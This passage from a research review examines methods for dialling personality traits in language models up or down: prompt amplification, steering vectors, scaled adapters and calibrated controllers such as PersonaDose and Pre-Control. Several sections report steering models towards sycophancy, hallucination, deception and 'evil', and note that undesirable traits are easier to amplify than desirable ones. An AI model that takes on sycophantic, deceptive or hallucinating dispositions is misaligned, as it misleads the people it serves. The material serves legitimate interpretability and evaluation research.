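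The effect of sliders varied widely across the 35 traits. For tenseness, the slope rose from 0.10 with prompts to 0.99 with sliders, and for anger it rose from 0.17 to 0.81. But it fell from 0.40 to 0.25 for warmth, from 0.34 to 0.10 for friendliness, and from 0.32 to 0.04 for agreeableness. This is probably because the model is warm and agreeable by default. If "Be warm" barely changes the logits, there is little difference to multiply, and much of that difference may have nothing to do with warmth. Forgiveness does not fit this explanation, since its slope rose from 0.23 to 0.84. A developer who wants to adjust warmth, probably one of the most common requests, may still do better with numbers in the prompt.

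Zhang and colleagues also use this calculation to show users what each slider has done. For every token in the finished text, the software divides the token's probability by the probability it would have had with that slider at 0. It then highlights words that the slider made more or less likely. When the researchers moved a slider, the highlights correctly predicted whether a token's probability would rise or fall in 81% of cases. Tokens without a highlight should have been near chance, but they still moved in the direction of their ratio 67% of the time, so the highlights were only 14 percentage points more accurate. Highlights on words that a slider made less likely were right only 58% of the time.

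### Costs

Amplifying one prompt roughly doubles the computation, because the model has to run twice for every token. Malleable Prompting needs two runs plus one for each slider that works by λ, so three such sliders take five runs. Doing the runs in parallel limits the delay but not the hardware use. Sanchez and colleagues compared running a model twice per token with running a model twice as large once. Performance did not differ significantly on five of nine standard tasks, and each option did better on two of the other four. These tasks measured correct answers, so the results do not show which option would express a trait more precisely.

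The method also needs access to the model's logits at every step and the ability to change them before the next token is chosen. Zhang's group used GPT-5.3 to find the trait phrases in a user's prompt but had to generate the text with Qwen3-8B, whose logits they could access. He and colleagues note that a hosted model would work if its provider returned log-probabilities. The largest model that Dong's or Zhang's group steered has 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the leading commercial models, which already follow graded prompts better.

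High strengths damage other abilities. In the test of checkable instructions, accuracy rose at λ = 2 in all five models, by an average of about 3 points in the results table (5.2 in the text). At λ = 3, it was lower than with ordinary prompting in four of them. Code generation got worse at a lower strength. Sanchez and colleagues found that a code model with 2 billion parameters solved 19.5% of programming problems on the first attempt with ordinary prompting, 20.9% at λ = 1.5 and 16.5% at λ = 2. They also found that amplification narrowed the model's choice of next token, which is likely to make its texts less varied.

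Dong and colleagues recommend starting between λ = 1.5 and λ = 2 and going higher only if the model still doesn't follow its prompt. Qwen 2.5 14B's score as a weak student fell to 11% only at λ = 3, by which point most of the models had become worse at following ordinary instructions. A developer who uses one model for several tasks may therefore need a different λ for each, and has to check both the trait and the quality of the work at every setting.

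## Experiments that scale activations or adapter weights

Amplifying a prompt changes the logits, at the end of a model's computation. Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can also intervene earlier, by adding a vector to the activations or changing the weights. With either of these methods, the prompt doesn't need to mention the trait.

### Making and using a steering vector

A model represents each token as a list of activations, which every layer updates in turn. A steering vector is another list of the same length. To make one, researchers usually collect activations from answers that show a trait and from answers that do not, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Anything the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions, mostly cancels out. The result points from less of the trait towards more.

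To use the vector v, the software multiplies it by a strength α and adds it to the activations h at one of the layers:

h → h + αv.

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, while real ones contain thousands. If the activations average (3, 1) in warm answers and (1, 2) in cold ones, the difference v is (2, −1). If a model's activations partway through a new answer are (1, 1), adding αv changes them to (2, 0.5) at α = 0.5 and (3, 0) at α = 1. At α = −1 they become (−1, 2), which pushes the model away from warmth. The remaining layers then use the changed activations.

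Many recent studies build on *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic automated this procedure and applied it to a few undesirable traits, including sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pipeline for the Big Five. A language model turns a written description of a trait into five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions that invite the trait, and a rubric for a judge. In each pair, one prompt encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model to be steered answers half the questions under both kinds of prompt, which gives the two groups of activations. The other half is for testing. The resulting vector is, in effect, a stored version of the prompts' effect on the model, and its strength can be adjusted.

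α can take any value but, as Jin and colleagues stress, it is not a scale of behaviour. One reason is that vectors differ in length depending on how researchers make them. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* compared vectors made by subtracting averages with vectors taken from a linear classifier, a formula that learns to tell two kinds of activations apart. On two of the three models, the classifier vectors needed strengths about 20 times as large for a comparable effect. On the third, the classifier vectors needed strengths less than a twentieth as large as on the other two. Unlike λ, which equals ordinary prompting at 1, α has a fixed meaning only at 0.

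Steering takes little extra compute, because the model runs only once per token and adding the steering vector takes almost no time. But like prompt amplification, it requires access to the model's internals.

### Response curves for single traits

Feng and colleagues made ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five traits, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score the steered answers from 0 to 100. The table shows nine of the ten vectors.

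| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | – | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

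The range is wide for some traits. For example, a single vector takes the model from mostly reserved to almost as outgoing as the judge's scale allows. Feng and colleagues also report that scores rise monotonically with positive strengths. This is true of eight of the ten traits, and the other two, dependable and calm, slip by only about a point near the top of the scale.

The scores are much less evenly spaced. The score for solitary rises by about 16 points for each of the last two steps, but the score for careless rises by 81 points and then by 12. A strength between α = 0 and α = 1 may produce moderate carelessness, but the experiment did not test any in that range.

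In a second test, the steered model responded to scenarios based on a 44-item personality questionnaire, and the judge rated the responses from 1 to 5. Feng and colleagues report a strong linear relationship, with a correlation above 0.9 between α and the rating for most traits. This is limited evidence of even spacing, because the correlation can be that high even when the steps are uneven. For example, the table's scores for "careless" at α = 0, 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.92 with α, although nearly all the change happens between 0 and 1.

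In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) made their vectors from linear classifiers trained to separate texts high and low in a Big Five trait. Llama 3 8B responded to questionnaire statements in short sentences of its own, and GPT-4 rated each sentence from 1 to 5. For all three traits tested separately, the rating rose steadily with α, from the low end of the trait towards the high end.

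These curves leave out every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50%. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a big increase usually means the text has become incoherent. The researchers also use this limit, along with a 25% limit on the drop in a standard quality score, to decide how far a user can move each slider. Removing the broken settings is sensible in a product, but it means the curves are monotonic partly because of where the researchers cut them off. The paper's description of the vectors as "precise, continuous control knobs" goes further than the evidence. The curves show that the trait gets stronger as the setting increases within a safe range, but the researchers did not test whether a user could request a specific rating, such as 3.5, and get it.

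Other studies have found mixed results on whether classifiers make good steering vectors. In small Llama models, *The Steerable Self* found that adding the difference between two averages (a difference vector) gave the most consistent response in both directions, raising judge scores by about 25% at the best layer, while classifier vectors did not reliably change behaviour. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, classifier vectors succeeded less often than difference vectors on Qwen3-1.7B (10.7% compared with 18.7%) but slightly more often on a Gemma model and a Llama model. The better choice seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

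### A vector learned from degrees

Most steering vectors come from two groups of answers at opposite extremes of a trait. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) tried to include intermediate levels too. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. They then recorded the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions in character, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. A vector learned from hundreds of different scores might give finer control than one learned from a simple contrast.

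The results do not support this. In one test, the model had to pick the five statements that best described it from five extraverted and five introverted ones. As α rose, extraverted statements replaced introverted ones in steps. Some steps were inevitable because the number of extraverted statements must be whole, but they also came at uneven intervals. When α went beyond 0.4 in either direction, the model produced gibberish. Feng and colleagues went up to 2 with their vectors, so the limit of 0.4 applies only to this set-up.

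Within the limit, steering made little visible difference to open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision. Frising and Balcells read these answers without scoring them, so they may have missed small effects. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model also chose extraverted statements at every steering strength, including those that had made it introverted before.

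One possible reason is that they added the vector only at the last token of the input, whereas Hoppe and colleagues added theirs at every token the model generated. The effect of a single addition could easily fade over a long answer. Even so, a developer who combines the two kinds of control cannot assume that a response curve measured under one system prompt will hold under another.

### Loss of coherence at high strengths

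Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including writing in capital letters, being sycophantic and impersonating Marie Curie. As the steering strength α increased from 1 to 20, the trait score typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance (how well the answer addresses the question) fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

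The trait score falls because a judge cannot find much extraversion in a string of repeated words. This complicates calibration, since two different strengths can produce the same trait score, one with readable text and the other with broken text. Fitting strengths to trait scores therefore works only on the rising part of the curve.

Across all trials, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. One baseline used a Llama model and the other a GPT-4 model, but the paper does not state which score belongs to which. If the trials include the very high strengths, a developer would lose less relevance at a well-chosen strength than these averages suggest.

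The model expressed some kinds of behaviour much more strongly than others. The prompts were simple and fixed, each consisting of "You are" followed by a description.

| Kind of behaviour | Trait score with steering | Trait score with a Llama prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
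| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a model's disposition but cannot supply knowledge. For example, adding a "Marie Curie" vector may change the style of an answer without adding facts about her life. This conclusion is plausible, and the gaps in the last two rows of the table are large. The small advantages in the first two rows are less trustworthy because the paper is inconsistent. Elsewhere it reports that character types reached higher peaks than personality traits, the reverse of the table's order, and a caption gives a different Llama model as the baseline than the text does.

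For a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between the two groups of examples had a correlation of only −0.05 with steering performance, so developers cannot use it to predict whether a vector will work.

### How the useful range moves

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* maps the useful range of α in much more detail. It covers 150 concepts, including emoji, explicit warnings and the persona of a caring friend, with 50 prompts and three small models. A judge labelled about 1.4 million answers as understeered (the concept is missing), successful or oversteered (the answer no longer makes sense). On a sample of 600, the judge's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

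Answers went from understeered to oversteered within a narrow range of α for some concepts, but changed gradually for others, which left plenty of usable settings. The prompt also had an effect, though a smaller one. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and the kind of vector, partly because many of the strengths were bound to be too weak or too strong. Surface features such as emoji and capital letters had the lowest success rates, between 7% and 15%.

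In this study, an answer succeeds if it is sensible and contains the concept. This criterion doesn't distinguish a slightly caring answer from a very caring one, so the study can't show how many degrees of a trait fit into the useful range. But the width of that range still limits control over the trait. If α = 3 has no effect and α = 4 produces nonsense, every intermediate degree has to lie between those two values, and the right value may change from one question to the next.

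The researchers also trained a classifier to reduce the computation needed for the search. It compares the steered and unsteered activations during the first six tokens and predicts how the whole answer will turn out. For difference vectors, its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.8 for concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 for new ones. A developer could use such a predictor to reject a bad strength after a few words, instead of generating and judging the full answer.

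### Traits that are already present

In the table from Feng and colleagues, compassion, dependability and calm were near the maximum before any steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, an audit of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, suggests this is common. It calls a trait natural if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains at most 10 points at the highest strength. A trait is intractable if it starts below 70 and gains at most 10 points, or if researchers cannot make a usable vector for it. Most of the remaining traits are steerable in the sense defined earlier.

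| Group of traits | Number of traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of a clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General personality and style | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Manner of a primary school teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Behaviour when carrying out tasks | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

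"Evil" is one of the five intractable general traits because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to build its vector. Of the 53 traits, 28 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 18 in gpt-oss-20b, so a vector library that works on one model may be much less useful on another.

The natural traits include many that developers would want, such as empathy, patience and gentleness. Steering added most to exaggerated or undesirable behaviour, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the clinician traits desirable and ten undesirable. The seven included all six traits that were natural in both models, and all ten undesirable traits were steerable. Training has apparently brought the models close to the top of the scale for desirable traits, which leaves more room to increase undesirable ones.

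The paper concludes that "slider" is a poor description of these vectors, which are better for mapping a model's tendencies than for controlling them. This seems too pessimistic for natural traits, because the audit tested no negative strengths. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, a strength of −1 lowered calm from 96 to 55 and compassion from 91 to 72. A control that only weakens a trait would still be useful to someone who finds a model's default manner too sweet, though not to a developer who wants more empathy than the model already shows.

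In the audit, gpt-oss-20b scored both its own answers and Qwen's. GPT-4.1-mini's scores produced similar curves in a check on three traits.

### Adding and subtracting traits

If traits are directions, adding their vectors should combine them. Feng and colleagues found that adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. This is appealing because graded prompts often worked poorly for two traits at once. But the directions are not fully separate. For example, the nervous and careless vectors overlap, so adding one also adds some of the other.

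The same group also let the model set its own strengths. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation and predicts a number between −2 and 2 for each trait, and the software adds up the corresponding vectors. The software ignores strengths from −0.5 to 0.5, inclusive, so it never applies the smallest adjustments. In one example, an overworked food truck owner sounds frazzled when someone invites him to weekly meetings. The system averaged 9.60 on a personality benchmark, against 9.61 for a fine-tuned model, but that benchmark measures how convincingly a model expresses a trait and does not test moderate amounts.

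Hoppe and colleagues had much less success with simply combining vectors. They wanted to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable all at once, with each vector applied at a different layer. When they trained the vectors separately, the text degenerated before the traits had moved far. They attribute this to the first vector changing the activations that reach later layers, so that the second vector is applied to activations unlike those it was trained on.

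They solve this by training the vectors one after another. They apply the first vector at random strengths, record the resulting activations further along, and train the second classifier on a mixture of altered and normal activations. The third classifier learns from activations altered by both earlier vectors. Each new vector therefore has to work at any setting of the earlier sliders. The table gives the ratings on the scale from 1 to 5.

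| Method | Extraversion (goal: higher) | Neuroticism (goal: higher) | Agreeableness (goal: lower) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained one after another | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Trained one after another, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The sequential method beats separate training, with larger changes in all three traits and about half the perplexity. But at randomly chosen layers (last row), sequentially trained vectors had almost no effect, and extraversion even fell. Choosing the right layers evidently matters at least as much as preventing interference, which Hoppe and colleagues call the main bottleneck.

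The method also raised perplexity by 46%, just inside the researchers' limit of 50%, and they note that each additional trait lowers the safe strength of the others. Some of the steered sentences are caricatures. For example, when asked about having few artistic interests, the model called itself a diva who always has to be the star. The experiment targeted an extreme personality, and the researchers chose the strengths that came closest to it. They did not test whether the same vectors could produce a slightly extraverted and moderately neurotic personality.

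The audit tested pairs more systematically, applying both vectors at full strength in Qwen3-8B for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and both scores fell by more than 20 points in the other 40, compared with steering for one trait alone. Those 40 failures all came from pairs of steerable traits, and none from the 51 pairs that included a natural trait.

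Some of the failed pairs may have received too much steering because both vectors were added at full strength. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length sum to a vector about 1.4 times as long as either. These pairs might work at half strength, where a developer who wants moderate traits would probably start. Feng and colleagues' good results with addition came from only a few combinations, and the audit suggests that a different selection could have given worse results.

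### Scaling an adapter

A developer can also train the trait into the weights and scale the result, instead of changing activations during each answer. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of computation and produces a new model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights W fixed and trains a small addition, ΔW, called an adapter. ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix.

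Because the adapter is a separate addition, software can multiply it by a scale s before using it:

W → W + sΔW.

At s = 0 the model is unchanged, at s = 1 it behaves as trained, and at s = 0.5 it has half the change in its weights. A negative s reverses the change. An adapter's effect depends on the input because the model multiplies ΔW by the incoming activations, whereas a steering vector adds the same numbers every time. This may help an adapter express a trait in a way that suits the question. But halving the weight change does not necessarily halve the warmth, so s needs calibration, as α does.

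In *Persona Cartography* (2026), Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait, and did most of their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Every adapter changed its own trait more than it changed the other traits, often with little or no loss of ability. Multiplying an adapter by a negative number reversed its effect, so an adapter trained to raise neuroticism could also lower it. When they combined an adapter that raised extraversion with one that lowered conscientiousness, each trait ended up close to where its adapter had put it alone.

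High scales caused damage here as well. With five adapters at once, scores on a general knowledge test became much more likely to drop once the scales added up to more than about 2. Larger models were less affected. Adapters may also reduce persona drift. Over conversations of 15 turns, a system prompt that reduced openness gradually lost its effect, while an adapter kept openness low. However, the researchers did not match the two methods for strength at the start, and ran only 20 conversations with each.

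A control adapter, trained on a description of a character with no unusual traits, still changed the model. It made the model apologise when it had done nothing wrong almost as often as the agreeableness adapter did. Part of an adapter's effect therefore comes from the training procedure, and a higher s scales that part along with the trait.

### Adapters from partway through training

*Fusian* gets intermediate levels of a trait from adapters saved during training. Chen and Pan trained Qwen3-14B towards one end of a personality dimension, such as extraversion, and after every update they saved the adapter and gave the model a questionnaire. The score tended to rise during training, with some ups and downs, so an adapter from the middle of training often produced a moderate score. They removed the unstable adapters and kept a set with evenly spaced scores.

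A small network then learns how to mix these adapters for any requested level. The mixing weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the result stays between the trained adapters, whereas scaling an adapter by more than 1 takes the model outside the range covered in training.

*Fusian* compares this with scaling a single weight vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original. Scaling moves the weights along a straight line, which apparently works well for some traits and hardly at all for others. With the scaled vector, the correlation between requested and measured levels was 0.84 for both thinking and feeling but −0.15 for intuition, where a higher request tended to produce a slightly lower score. Averaged over eight traits, the correlation was 0.62 for the scaled vector, 0.69 for picking the saved adapter with the nearest score, and 0.88 for the mixture.

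The comparison favours the mixture, because the network learned its weights on the same questionnaire that the researchers used for the final test. The score also measures the balance between the two ends of a dimension, not how strongly a model expresses either. It divides the points for one end by the points for both, and neutral answers earn no points. A model that gave 49 neutral answers and mildly agreed with one extraverted statement would therefore score 100% for extraversion. Nobody scored ordinary text from these models, so it is unclear whether a mixture set to 70% writes in a moderately extraverted way.

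### Training with trait scores as an input

Vectors and adapters usually start with an extreme version of a trait and weaken it, but a model can also learn moderate levels from texts that have them. *PsychAdapter* (2024) does this by adding a small set of weights that take personality scores as input alongside the text. In training, a separate model estimates the Big Five scores of social media and blog posts from their language, and the main model learns to predict each post given its scores. To generate text, a user enters the desired scores, and the prompt doesn't have to describe a personality. The method adds only 55,296 parameters to Gemma 2B, which has about 2 billion.

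Training on scores has an advantage over scaling because a moderate score corresponds to real training examples. The model has seen many posts by moderately extraverted people, whereas the way a vector is constructed doesn't ensure that setting α to half its maximum will produce text like theirs. Frising and Balcells also used graded scores, but only to find a direction in an already trained model, and they still had to steer the model along it.

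The input also has a meaning from the start because it uses the same scale as the scores in the training data, but this does not guarantee accuracy. Another model estimated those scores, and they reflect how personality shows in social media posts, where an extravert may write about parties and friends. An assistant explaining a tax form has little reason to mention either, so an experiment would have to measure how much, if at all, a higher extraversion score still changes the tone of the explanation.

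## Experiments that aim at a requested trait score

Most experiments with strength settings show only that a higher setting produces more of a trait, not which setting produces a requested score, such as a warmth of 60 out of 100. To find that setting by calibration, a researcher measures the average trait score at several settings on one group of questions, fits a curve to the averages, and finds where the curve reaches 60. The researcher then tests the setting on new questions, because it may not produce the same score on them.

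### Turning a score into a setting

Jin and colleagues fit the curve with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average | 10 | 30 | 26 | 70 | 90 |
| Fitted value | 10 | 28 | 28 | 70 | 90 |

The dip from 30 to 26 is probably noise, so the method replaces both values with their average, 28. It then joins the fitted points with straight lines, which puts a request for 60 at strength 2.76. Any strength from 1 to 2 should give 28, and the method uses the lowest, which makes sense because strong interventions tend to damage the text. Requests for 5 or 95 fall outside the curve's range, so the method marks them as unreachable.

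Isotonic regression fits a curve that cannot fall, so it fits poorly if the trait score really falls at high strengths, as it typically did in *What Can We Actually Steer?*. If the five averages were 10, 50, 90, 40 and 10, the fitted curve would be 47.5 at every strength above 0. A request for 80 would count as unreachable, even though strength 2 gives 90. Before fitting the curve, the researcher therefore has to leave out the strengths at which the model breaks down.

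A search can replace a fitted curve. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 10 to find the steering strength that gives a chosen level of coherence. About ten trials narrow the range to a width of 0.01. The same search would work for a trait score that rises steadily with strength, but it would have to be repeated for each new request, whereas one fitted curve covers every request within its range.

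### PersonaDose

Jin and colleagues' system, PersonaDose (September 2026), combines this procedure with a new way of changing activations. A steering vector pushes the activations in the same direction every time. PersonaDose instead trains a small network, the controller, which computes a direction from the current activations and a written description of the trait. The software moves the activations a short way in that direction and runs the controller again, for three steps in all:

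h → h + (T/3) × v(h, t, c).

Here h stands for the activations, v for the direction, c for the trait description and t for the elapsed time. The flow time T sets the strength. At T = 0 the activations don't change, and at T = 1.5 each step has length 0.5.

To train the controller, the researchers had each model answer questions while instructed to show a trait, and kept answers that scored at least 50 out of 100. The controller then learned to bring out such answers without the instructions. It trained on the same answers at random flow times between 0.5 and 2, so training did not tie T = 1 to a particular score. The model's own weights stayed fixed, and one controller per model handled all seven traits.

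The test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each trait had 20 questions, ten for calibration and ten for testing, and the researchers requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each result averages 100 answers, ten for each test question. These are the results for Qwen, with a dash for unreachable requests.

| Trait | Request: 20 | Request: 40 | Request: 60 | Request: 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
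| Sycophantic | 12.9 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 80.5 |
| Humorous | 21.0 | 38.3 | 63.1 | – |
| Apathetic | 19.1 | 31.7 | 51.6 | – |
| Impolite | 29.4 | 50.3 | 61.8 | – |
| Evil | 7.5 | 23.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Hallucinating | – | 39.0 | 55.6 | 61.3 |
| Optimistic | – | – | – | 87.3 |

At least on average, the prompts produced real intermediate levels of a trait, such as humour at 21, 38 and 63, rather than only turning it on or off. On all three models, whenever a trait had more than one reachable target, the scores came out in the same order as the targets.

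| Model | Mean targeting error | Reachable requests | Reachable and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 22 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 20 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.7 | 14 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

The errors are small compared with the average error of 20 points over the four targets that a model would have if it scored 50 whatever the request. But the reported errors cover only the 56 of 84 requests that calibration marked as reachable, and Gemma has the lowest error partly because half of its requests were excluded. Of the 56, 30 came within 5 points of the target and 12 missed by more than 10. The largest miss was almost 19 points, when Qwen scored too low on hallucination for a target of 80. In 52 of the 56 cases, the answers had an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.

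The controller was too weak to reach some requested scores, such as 80 for evil on Qwen. Other requested scores were too low, because flow time cannot be negative and this version of PersonaDose therefore cannot take a trait below the level the model shows without steering. Optimism had only one reachable target on each model, and hallucination had none on Gemma.

### Why each trait and model needs its own curve

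A flow time means little by itself, because the time needed to reach a given score depends on the model and the trait. For a sycophancy score of 40, calibration set the flow time to 0.38 on Llama, 1.11 on Qwen and 0.30 on Gemma. In a later version of the Qwen controller, a requested score of 60 required a flow time of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination.

That later version came from further training, which made the controller stronger. Reaching a sycophancy score of 60 took a flow time of 1.49 before the update and 0.87 after it. Jin and colleagues did not test the old setting on the new controller, but it would probably have overshot the target by 20 points or more, since the new controller already scored 81 at a flow time of 1.18. The controller therefore has to be recalibrated after any change, much as a new model requires a new search for phrases.

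Calibrating the updated Qwen controller for three traits required a judge to score 1,170 answers, or 390 per trait. A company could manage this without much trouble, but it would be a nuisance for an individual user. Once the calibration curve exists, new requests require no further calibration.

The coherence curve also needs checking on new questions. In a separate test, the researchers chose the strongest setting that kept average coherence at 75 or more on the calibration questions. On the test questions, coherence stayed above 75 for all three traits on Gemma, two on Qwen and one on Llama.

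### How much comes from the controller

Calibration works with any strength setting, so PersonaDose's accuracy may not come from its controller. A comparison with ordinary steering vectors, which are made by subtracting average activations, suggests that the controller mainly adds range. On Qwen, with coherence at 75 or above, PersonaDose reached an average score of 82.3 across evil, sycophancy and hallucination, compared with 64.0 for the vectors. All of this gain came from evil, where PersonaDose scored 71.5 and the vectors 3.3. The vectors scored slightly higher on sycophancy and clearly higher on hallucination.

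The researchers also calibrated the steering vectors in the same way. On Qwen, the vectors could reach 9 of 12 requests with an average error of 8.2, while the updated controller could reach 11 with an average error of 6.2. These averages cover different requests, so they do not show which method is more accurate. For the 17 requests that both methods could reach on Llama, scores from three other LLM judges showed no clear difference in targeting error, though all three rated PersonaDose 12 to 16 points more coherent. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from calibration, which can also help an ordinary steering vector.

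Graded prompts might benefit as well, as Zhou and colleagues' search for phrases suggests, but neither the main PersonaDose experiment nor the appendices compare PersonaDose with them. The main experiment compares it only with a version of the controller without the persona training and three kinds of steering vector.

### Averages, single answers and the judge

A request to PersonaDose sets the average trait score over many answers, but a user usually reads only one. The paper's sample answers show how far a single answer can be from that average. One question put to the updated Llama controller included the opinion that smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom.

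| Requested sycophancy | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the test questions | 10.2 | 38.1 | 60.8 | 78.2 |
| Score of the sample answer | 14.6 | 83.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |

The averages rise in fairly even steps, but the sample answers jump from little sycophancy to a lot and stay there. At the setting for 40, the model began by saying it couldn't agree more with the user's insightful observation. So an average of 38 may come from heavy flattery on some questions and very little on others. The sample answers about a fictional painting by Leonardo da Vinci show a similar jump. Their hallucination scores were 0.7, 0.0, 29.7 and 99.8, because the model denied that the painting existed at the first three settings and invented its dimensions at the last.

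Jin and colleagues selected these examples for readability and warn against treating them as evidence about single answers, so the examples don't show how common such jumps are. The spread of individual scores would show this, but the paper doesn't report it, though it does give confidence intervals for the averages. The averages may be enough for a researcher who wants groups of answers with different average levels of sycophancy, but they aren't enough for a user who wants one mildly flattering reply.

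The targeting error also depends on one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which scored both the calibration answers and the test answers. The error therefore shows how well the method can hit a target such as 60 on that judge's scale. The check with three other judges compared PersonaDose with steering vectors but did not report how large the errors were on each judge's own scale, and none of the scores came from people.

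### Editing activations towards a target during an answer

*Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents Pre-Control, a method that adjusts the activations as the answer develops, whereas calibration fixes a strength before the answer starts. Pre-Control uses a value function, a small network that predicts the finished answer's score from the activations partway through.

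The researchers trained the value function on complete answers scored by a reward model, a model that rates answers on several qualities. They trained it to make each prediction agree with its later predictions for the same answer and with the final score, because finishing each partial answer many times to see how it turns out would take too much computation. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

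While the model writes, the software compares the prediction V(h) with the target τ and edits the activations to reduce the squared gap:

h → h − α∇(V(h) − τ)².

∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the squared gap grows fastest, so the edit moves the opposite way. For example, suppose there is a single activation h, V(h) is 0.2 times h, h starts at 4, and the target is 0.5. The predicted score is 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. With α at 5, the first edit lowers h to 3.4 and the prediction to 0.68. The second lowers the prediction to about 0.61. Each edit removes 40% of the remaining gap, and the edits stop when the prediction is close enough to the target. If the prediction had been too low, the same formula would have raised it.

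An ordinary steering vector has no such stopping point. The user of Pre-Control also chooses τ, which is in units of the score, rather than α, which only sets the size of each edit. In one test, α values from 0.001 to 0.1 gave almost the same success rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, using five qualities at once, each on a scale from 0 to 4. For general questions, the qualities were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For programming tasks, they included style, readability and the amount of explanation. An answer succeeded only if it matched all five requested levels, and answers that already matched without intervention did not count. The table compares the method's success rate with that of a prompt that described the scale and stated the five numbers.

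| Requested levels | Llama, prompt | Llama, Pre-Control | Phi, prompt | Phi, Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions: 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| General questions: 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Programming: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 9.5 | 26.2 |
| Programming: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6.1 | 30.7 | 2.2 | 22.3 |

Pre-Control beat the prompt every time, and by a wide margin for programming. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for Phi's programming results (24.1 and 24.8), but Pre-Control's advantage holds with those too. For four other combinations, neither method succeeded more than 3% of the time.

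The paper describes this as high accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with failure rates of 69% to 98%. But the test is strict, since a method that hit each quality half the time, independently, would hit all five only 3% of the time. The average distance from the target is more informative. For Llama's general answers with targets of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, the five gaps added up to 2.19 levels without intervention, 2.17 with the prompt and 2.16 with Pre-Control, so neither method helped much. Pre-Control did better on programming with a target of 2 for every quality, where it reduced the total from 2.95 to 1.95.

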